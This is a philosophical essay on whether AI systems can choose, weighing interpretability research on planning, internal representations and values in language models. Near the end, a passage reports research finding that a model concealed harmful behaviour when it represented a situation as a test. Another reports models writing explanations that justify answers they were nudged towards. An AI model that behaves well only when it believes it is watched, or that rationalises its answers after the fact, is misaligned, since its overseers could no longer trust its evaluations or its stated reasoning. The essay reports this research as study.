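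*Minds, Brains, and Programs* has a more persuasive example. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, following instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols that he can't read, and giving answers as good as a native speaker's. Suppose someone passes in a note asking whether he wants tea or coffee, and the instructions lead him to pass out the symbol for tea. He hasn't chosen tea. A functionalist can agree, because the symbol doesn't have the role of a desire for tea. He would pass out the same symbol whether or not he was thirsty, and he wouldn't be disappointed to get coffee. So the example shows that producing the right words isn't enough for choosing, but not that a system whose states did have the right roles would also need experience.

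### Is consciousness for choosing?

Pierson and Trout (2005), in *What is Consciousness For?*, think consciousness is for volition. They think it evolved so that animals could make an effort to keep their attention on something for longer than their brains would automatically, and then move accordingly. One of their examples is the question of whether a man should be allowed to marry his widow's sister. Many people see no objection at first, but then feel that something is wrong. They can ignore this feeling, or make an effort to follow it up until they realize that a man who has a widow is dead.

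To show why such effort is useful, Pierson and Trout imagine a zebra without consciousness that always runs away from lions. One day it runs straight into a herd of elephants, which trample it. A conscious zebra could have kept its attention on the idea of standing still and perhaps survived. They anticipate the objection that evolution could have programmed the first zebra to avoid elephants. They reply that no animal has a program for every situation, and that a program for correcting errors may contain errors too.

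But a system doesn't need a separate instruction for every situation. A chess program can find a good move in a position nobody has foreseen by working out what would follow from each move. A zebra that could predict where its escape route led might avoid the elephants in the same way. Any such system will have limits, but so do conscious animals, and Pierson and Trout themselves say that people often fail to correct their mistakes.

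Pierson and Trout also define volitional action from the start as freely willed action that is neither deterministic nor algorithmic nor random. By this definition, trivially, no algorithm has volition, and anyone who thinks that brain processes are deterministic must conclude that they can't produce volition on their own. Pierson and Trout accept that their theory requires a new force of nature or a new property of a known one. They support it partly by appealing to the experience of making an effort, but that experience doesn't show whether something determined the effort. Volition in the sense of settling what one does by choosing doesn't require any of this.

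Their evidence about people is more useful. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet can guess fairly well what is there. According to research that Pierson and Trout cite, these people don't reach for a glass of water in the blind area even when they are thirsty. Consciousness also fades as actions become automatic. Experienced drivers, for example, are aware of few of the turns and touches of the brake that they noticed as learners. This is good evidence that, in people, information usually has to be conscious before it can guide a deliberate act.

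It is weaker evidence that deliberate action depends on experience itself. Perhaps information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, and deliberate action needs only this availability. If so, a machine could have the availability without the experience. Even if consciousness evolved for volition, it wouldn't follow that volition requires consciousness. Birds' wings evolved for flying, but some young spiders fly without wings, on threads of silk.

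Pierson and Trout also ask why evolution would make animals suffer pain if they could only react to it automatically. They say that someone born unable to feel pain might decide to keep reading while sitting on a hot stove. This shows how useful pain is, but on their own account the reader has still made a decision. If someone told her that she was burning, she would presumably get up, because she doesn't want to be injured. So a chooser can value avoiding an injury without feeling the pain that usually makes people avoid it. This doesn't show that a being that had never felt anything could value something, and there are no agreed cases of such a being.

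### A company that disagrees with its directors

List and Pettit argue that a well-organised company can have representational and motivational states of its own, even though it is not an organism and, as far as anyone can tell, is not conscious. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that List means this claim literally, because he thinks social scientists couldn't otherwise make sense of what firms, courts and states do.

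It might seem that a company's opinions are just those of most of its directors. Suppose a bus company has three directors, who have to decide whether to run a bus at six in the morning. They agree that the company should run it if, and only if, there would be enough passengers and there are enough drivers. They vote as follows:

| | Enough passengers? | Enough drivers? | Run the bus? |
|---|---|---|---|
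| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the company goes by the vote in the last column, it will cancel the bus even though its board accepts that there are enough passengers and enough drivers. If the board votes only on passengers and drivers and then draws the conclusion, the company will run a bus that two of its three directors oppose.

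Suppose the company decides whether to run the bus based on its answers to the two questions. If Beth had also doubted that there were enough passengers, and Carl had also doubted that there were enough drivers, the directors would still have been two to one against the bus. But the company would have answered no to both questions and wouldn't have run the bus. So we can't work out the company's view about running the bus from the directors' views about running it.

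In 2002 List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with another procedure doesn't solve the problem if the new procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, treats all members equally, and answers every question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. Any such procedure will sometimes give the group inconsistent views or leave it without an answer. To avoid this, a group has to let its view on one question depend on its views on others, much as a person does when she reasons. The members' opinions and the procedure together still determine everything the company concludes, so the proof doesn't show that the company has a mind beyond its members.

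The company may also meet the enactivist conditions, since its fares pay the drivers, the drivers keep the buses running, and the buses bring in fares. If fuel becomes expensive, the company can raise its fares to avoid going bankrupt. Tomczyk argues that the enactivist approach can show that groups of people are autonomous agents, but the approach based on intentions can't.

Manuel Velasquez thinks that companies only seem to have intentions. According to Fourie, Velasquez argues that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that only individuals have "intrinsic" intentionality, because each has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally reside. A company has only "as-if" intentionality. When we say it intends something, we may be comparing it to a person, or someone may have declared that we should treat it like one, as the law often does. In *Debunking Corporate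 Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez also argues that people who believe in corporate agents misunderstand how intentions cause actions.

The law's declarations don't explain how the bus company behaves. Once its board has accepted that there are enough passengers, the company may order a larger bus, and it may cancel the order if a survey later shows that few people would use the bus. The company's records and routines would work this way even if no court treated it as a person. If comparing the company to a person predicts this behavior, the comparison must also be right about something. If Velasquez calls the company's beliefs "as-if" only because the company isn't conscious, he needs a further argument that beliefs require consciousness, and MacBride's isn't strong enough.

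Velasquez is more convincing when he says that the actions originate in the members. The company can compare its options only because its directors understand them, whereas a person's brain cells don't understand her options for her. We could explain the early bus by saying that three people each decided how to vote and agreed to follow a rule, without mentioning any further chooser. For a single decision, this explanation is at least as good as List and Pettit's. Theirs becomes better if new directors take over and the company keeps acting on its existing views until it has reason to change them. If each new board ignored the last one's decisions, there would be little reason to say that the company had views of its own.

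## Do present AI systems meet the two conditions?

Researchers can change one internal state of an AI system while leaving the rest alone, which they can rarely do with a rat and never with a group such as a board of directors. The easiest systems to examine are programs that learn from reward. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes this kind of learning, called reinforcement learning, as a cycle in which a program observes its environment, acts and receives a numerical reward. The program learns to maximize its total reward over time.

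Programs can learn to choose actions in two ways. A model-free learner stores a single number for each action in each situation, its estimate of the reward the action will bring. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and, separately, how much each result is worth, then uses both to choose an action.

### A devaluation test for programs

Suppose each program has one lever that delivers pellets, worth 10 each, and another that delivers sugar, worth 8. Whenever the model-free learner presses a lever and receives a reward $r$, it adjusts its number $Q$ for that lever:

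$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the program learns. With enough practice at both levers, the program's numbers settle at about 10 for the pellet lever and 8 for the sugar lever. By then both programs rank the pellet lever higher.

We now halve the value of a pellet to 5 without letting either program press a lever. The model-based learner looks up what the pellet lever delivers, finds the new value, and switches to sugar at once. The model-free learner keeps pressing the pellet lever, because it stores 10 as the value of pressing that lever and nothing in the program refers to pellets. If the lever goes on delivering pellets and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the stored value falls to 9, then 8.2, then 7.56, and the program switches on its fourth press. After that, the two programs behave identically. Experimenters withhold the food when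 they test rats to prevent this relearning from hiding the difference.

The model-free learner values in the thin sense, since it ranks its actions and acts on the ranking. But it doesn't grasp its alternatives, because it represents nothing that would follow from them. Its score of 10 could come from a guaranteed pellet worth 10 or an even chance of a pellet worth 20, and it stores nothing that would distinguish the two. It does score the lever it doesn't press, so scoring an unchosen act isn't enough for grasping an alternative.

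The model-based learner meets both conditions, in a very small world. We can reverse its choice by changing only what a pellet is worth or only what the lever delivers. The philosopher Patrick Butlin makes a similar distinction. He thinks reinforcement learners can be agents in a minimal sense, and that those that use a model to look ahead can act for reasons.

We can't tell which kind of system a network has become from how engineers trained it. If they use a model-free method but keep changing what the outcomes are worth during training, the network may learn to track those changes because doing so gets it more reward. Developers first train language models to predict text and then often train them further with rewards. To find out whether these models represent options, we have to examine the trained models.

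### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. These probabilities don't show that the model grasps thousands of alternatives, because they could be like the model-free learner's numbers, with no representation of what would follow from each token. Better evidence would be a state that represents something the model could write later and that affects what it writes now.

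Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, describe the best-known evidence of this kind, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Lindsey's group gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began that line, it already had internal states for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the state for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the middle of the line changed too, to "a powerful habit". When they inserted a state for "green", the model ended its line with "green" even though it didn't rhyme.

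These interventions provide causal evidence that the recordings of rats at a fork in a maze did not, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and saw its behaviour change. They show that the model had states for more than one possible ending, and that the state for the ending it wrote helped to shape the words leading up to it. They don't show that the model compared the two endings. The more active state may simply have determined which one it wrote, as the last appetite determines the action in Hobbes's account of deliberation.

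Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't examine. They tested 23 models that anyone can download, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. To move a model from one rhyme to another, they recorded its average activity $\bar{x}$ at the end of many lines rhyming with "pain" and of many lines rhyming with "sick", and took the difference:

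$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}}\right).$$

They then added $s$ to the model's activity at a single token, at the end of a new line that rhymed with "sick", and let the model continue. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without interference. The words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues moved it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

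The middle of a line might change without preparing for the rhyme. To check, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model supply the missing word. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick". If a model had built the line towards its rhyme, it should supply a word with the right sound more often than chance, even without the first line, and all the models did.

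### How far ahead?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They say a model plans only if it represents a later word, and that representation causes it both to write the word and to write a context that suits it. They argue that being able to read a later word off a model's internal states isn't enough. If a program always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a researcher could probably predict many later numbers from its states, but the program doesn't need to plan anything.

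Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" here, a model must already have selected a noun such as "accountant". In Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they found states that represented the coming noun. When they switched these states off, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was needed. When they made the states five times as active in cases where a model had failed to write "an", the model became much more likely to write it. The same changes had almost no effect on sentences that required "a". A model can get those right without planning, since "a" is more common and is what it writes by default.

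The state for "accountant" might favour "an" only because of how the network happens to encode words. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the state while holding the model's other states fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, so the plan seems to work through other states that promote "a" or "an".

Only the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when it should have. Some of the smaller models had internal states representing the right noun, but those states had too little effect on what they wrote. In a related counting task, they could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". This is a small version of the problem discussed earlier with rats and people, who can have the knowledge they need without acting on it.

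Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in couplets than Maar and colleagues did. In the larger models, inserting a new rhyme changed the last word in about 40 per cent of cases, but the altered wording before it made the new rhyme no more likely than the original wording did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in their largest model, though they found some for short phrases, such as "in the night".

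The two teams used different tests, which may explain much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and tested whether the rest leaned towards the rhyme more than chance would predict. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the altered wording suited the new rhyme better than the original did, which is a harder test to pass. Both teams found that larger models plan more. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that a model can contain plenty of information about a coming rhyme at a particular point without that point helping to produce it, and that this varies with the model's size and design. None of these open models is among the most capable now in use, so the best ones may plan further ahead than these results show.

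### Thinking of one thing while writing another

A chooser must also be able to represent something it isn't doing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read what a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says it. For each word, they calculated how much, on average over a thousand texts, a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its tendency to say that word now or later. They could then see which words the model's current activity favoured.

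Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. As it copied, internal states for "orange" and "lemon" became active, though neither word appeared in its output. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, states for "nine" and then "seven" became active. Telling models to ignore a topic made the state for that topic less active than telling them to think about it, but more active than not mentioning it. People told not to think of a white bear also have trouble keeping it out of mind.

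In another experiment, they told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the state for "soccer" was active. When they replaced it with the state for "rugby", the model said "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such as animals and countries, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

A model represents a concept in many ways, and only a small part of that representation disposes it to say the word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped just this part, the model's answer changed as intended in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest, which made up about 93 per cent of the variation in the representation. So a model's answer depends on a particular set of states, and the network can contain a great deal of information about soccer that doesn't affect which sport the model names.

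These are good reasons to think that a model can have something in mind and that this can determine what it reports. They are weaker evidence that it can choose between alternatives. Nothing in the instruction makes soccer a better answer than rugby, so the model is like the shopper with identical cans of soup. And although it represents soccer before it answers, the experiment doesn't show that it also considered rugby.

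Many current systems write out their reasoning before they act, often listing options and what would follow from each. If this text helps to produce the choice, it is the grasp of alternatives that the old analysis requires. But it doesn't always help. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations that justified those answers. In such cases, the model seems to have settled on the answer first and reasoned towards it. One way to test whether a system's written deliberation matters is to change one prediction in it, for example that the bus will be late, and see whether the system acts differently.

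### Do language models value anything?

Mazeika and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) ask whether language models just parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions. They present a model with many choices and check whether its answers fit a single utility function. They report that more capable models' answers fit better.

A model may not give the same answer every time, so fitting utilities to its choices takes some statistics. A common method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that how much someone likes an option varies around an average from one occasion to the next. If the averages for options $A$ and $B$ are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and their variances are $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, the probability of choosing $A$ is

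$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and larger differences into higher probabilities.

Suppose we repeatedly ask a model which of two gifts it prefers, and each variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. The model chooses a kettle over a mug 84 per cent of the time, which puts the kettle 1 unit above the mug. It chooses the mug over a pen 69 per cent of the time, which puts the mug half a unit above the pen. The kettle should then be 1.5 units above the pen, and the model should choose it over the pen 93 per cent of the time. If it does, one scale fits all its answers. If it chooses the kettle only half the time, no scale of this kind fits them well.

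Coherence is some evidence of valuing, because random answers wouldn't be coherent. But a model could give coherent answers because it has learned how a sensible person would fill in the questionnaire. Its ranking might then have no more effect on what it does than the food critic's ranking has on where he eats. Suppose an assistant says that it prefers short meetings to long ones, and we then let it arrange some meetings. If their lengths bear no relation to what it said, we have found a belief about what to say rather than a value.

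The way researchers ask can also create or hide a preference. If a model always picks the first option, and we ask every question in both orders and average the answers, it will seem indifferent. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that the preferences language models express can change a great deal when the format of a question changes. List mentions a similar objection to attributing beliefs to language models, that they may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts.

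People are inconsistent too. An irrelevant number can change how much they offer for a bottle of wine, so some instability is compatible with having values. Instability becomes a serious problem when the wording of a question affects the answer more than its content does. If a model prefers a kettle to a pen in one format and the pen in another, and we can't reverse its choice by making the kettle much better or worse, then its answers depend on the format and not on how much it favours the kettle.

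Interventions on internal states provide better evidence than questionnaires do. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. They never trained it to act on those principles, but its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Internal states representing words like "honest" and "integrity" had become active in the relevant situations, and removing them eliminated most of the improvement.

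These states clearly affected what the model did, and they favoured some ways of acting over others, which is close to valuing in the thin sense. But they might instead work like beliefs. For instance, the model might already have had some tendency to be honest, and the states might have made it detect that a situation raised a question of honesty. To tell which, we would need to know whether removing the states also changed how the model represented the situation.

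Another of their experiments looks more like changing a belief. Developers often test models in made-up situations, which sometimes activate states for "fake" or "fictional" in the model. Gurnee and colleagues report that removing these states can bring out harmful behaviour that the model had concealed. An obvious interpretation is that the model behaves well partly because it represents the situation as a test. If so, researchers can already alter something belief-like and something value-like in language models separately, but they haven't yet altered both in the same decision and shown that changing either one can reverse it.

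### Voyager and the drones

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) argues that some AI systems already have functional free will. He explains in an interview with ZME Science that something has functional free will if an observer can't understand its behaviour without assuming that it makes free choices. Martela uses List's three conditions for free will. His claim is about agents that combine a language model with units for memory, planning and carrying out plans, not about language models on their own. Such an agent can set itself goals, break them down into steps, and adjust the steps in response to what happens.

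Martela examined only two systems, according to The Debrief. One is Voyager, which uses a language model to play Minecraft, a computer game in which players explore, gather materials and make tools. The other is "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela still thinks his conclusion applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

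The fictional drone can't add much evidence, because Martela's test depends on what we need to assume to explain a system's behaviour. The drone has only the behaviour that its author gives it, and the author can make up whatever behaviour the argument needs to be hard to explain without assuming that the drone makes choices.

Voyager is a better case. It proposes tasks for itself based on what it has and where it is, writes programs to carry them out, and keeps the ones that work. We can explain why it makes a pickaxe by saying that its goal is to get iron and that it represents a pickaxe as the way to get it. Martela requires this explanation to be indispensable, but it could be right without being so. We could test it more directly by changing the game so that iron is lying on the ground. If Voyager then stops making pickaxes, it was making them for the iron. A second test would leave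 the game as it was and tell Voyager to collect flowers instead. If it then gives up both iron and pickaxes, its goal was also affecting what it did. Passing both tests would be better evidence of choice than our finding it hard to describe Voyager in any other way.

List says that Martela's approach is broadly consistent with his own, with two differences. List aims to provide a framework for asking whether AI systems have free will, and does not claim that present ones do. He also avoids the phrase "functional free will" because it suggests a lesser version of some physical kind of free will, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

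### Are the goals just programmed?

Robin K. Hill, who teaches computer science and philosophy, takes the opposite view in Communications of the ACM. Hill writes that a computer's goals are "programmed in advance", and that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, does not "want" to win. When a printer produces one blank page after another, nobody thinks it is determined to use up all the paper. Like Samuel, Hill thinks that apparent will in a machine results from will that people exercised earlier.

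The printer has no goal, because it would go on printing blank pages whatever they led to. AlphaGo is more like the chess program that gives up its queen once the queen is worth little. If we reversed the values of winning and losing in its search through possible moves, it would favour moves that lose. A separate part of AlphaGo suggests promising moves before the search begins, and this part would go on suggesting moves that help it win until someone retrained it. So AlphaGo has something like a habit alongside something like a goal, and the goal affects how it plays.

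The fact that people gave AlphaGo its goal doesn't show that it has no goal. Hill's claim is also less accurate for language models. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), humans don't program these models directly, and the models learn their own strategies during training. Developers influence what a model comes to favour by choosing its training data and rewards, but nobody programmed Claude 3.5 Haiku to consider "rabbit" and "habit" before starting a line.

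Hill has a more interesting argument, based on the Turing machine, a simple mathematical description of any computer. It has symbols on a tape, internal states, and rules for what to do given each combination of symbol and state. Hill asks where in such a machine a volition could be, if a volition is what produces a goal. If it is written on the tape, something must have put it there. If it is one of the states, we can ask what caused the machine to have that state. A random change couldn't be a volition, because volition is deliberate. Hill also rejects the idea that volition could emerge from the machine as a whole, because emergent properties are only what observers project onto it.

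People don't meet this argument's standard either, since the teacher may have got her concern for dry books from her parents. We wouldn't look for her choice in any single neuron, so we have no reason to expect a machine's choice to be a single symbol or state. Hill could insist that a pattern across many states exists only for an observer, but then the same would be true of the pattern in the teacher's brain.

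### Which entity would be the chooser?

Suppose the teacher uses an AI assistant to plan her journeys, and it books the bus. The assistant consists of a language model, instructions that make the model play a helpful assistant, notes about her, and software that can access the bus company's website. If anything chose the bus, it could have been the language model, the character the model plays, or the whole system.

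List says that free will would belong to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer it runs on, just as a person has free will and her brain doesn't. This rules out the hardware, but the model, the character and the whole arrangement are all candidates at the higher level he means.

The same model may be running in thousands of conversations at once, recommending the bus in one and a walk in another. If the model by itself were a single chooser, it would be acting on conflicting goals at the same time. It seems better to say that the model supplies abilities and tendencies, and that a particular conversation turns these into a definite set of beliefs and preferences.

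The character may be substantial enough to make choices, unlike Hamlet, who doesn't decide what the actor does after the play. Developers train the model extensively to be one character, which Anthropic calls the Assistant, and Gurnee and colleagues found that this training changes the model internally. Afterward, states that reflect the Assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, become active while the model is still reading a user's message. If the model plays someone else, a state for "fictional" appears. If researchers write the start of the model's answer and it goes against the model's preferences, a state for "but" appears.

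This suggests that the Assistant is not just one role among many, though a model without a point of view of its own could also represent a story as fictional, as a reader does. If the Assistant's reactions do consistently guide what the model writes, we don't need to choose between the model and the character, because "the Assistant" then names a stable set of tendencies in the running model, much as a person's character is a set of tendencies in her.

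An agent that acts over a longer period chooses with more than its model and character. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe current AI agents as large models with added software for reasoning, memory and using tools, and they assess Claude 3.5 with tools as a different kind of agent from a chatbot that only completes text. The teacher's assistant may have only a line in its file of notes to record that she minds wet books more than being late. If she deletes that line, the assistant may book nothing and tell her to walk, though the model and the character are unchanged. The file is therefore part of what does the choosing, because it supplies one of the preferences that decide how she travels.

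We can therefore look for the smallest set of parts that contains both the predictions and the preferences and turns them into an act. In a chatbot, this may be the model running on one conversation. In the teacher's assistant, it includes the notes and the software that makes the booking. Developers could also use one model to predict how each journey would go and another, with no information about buses, to score the predictions. The pair might then choose the bus, although neither model could do so alone.
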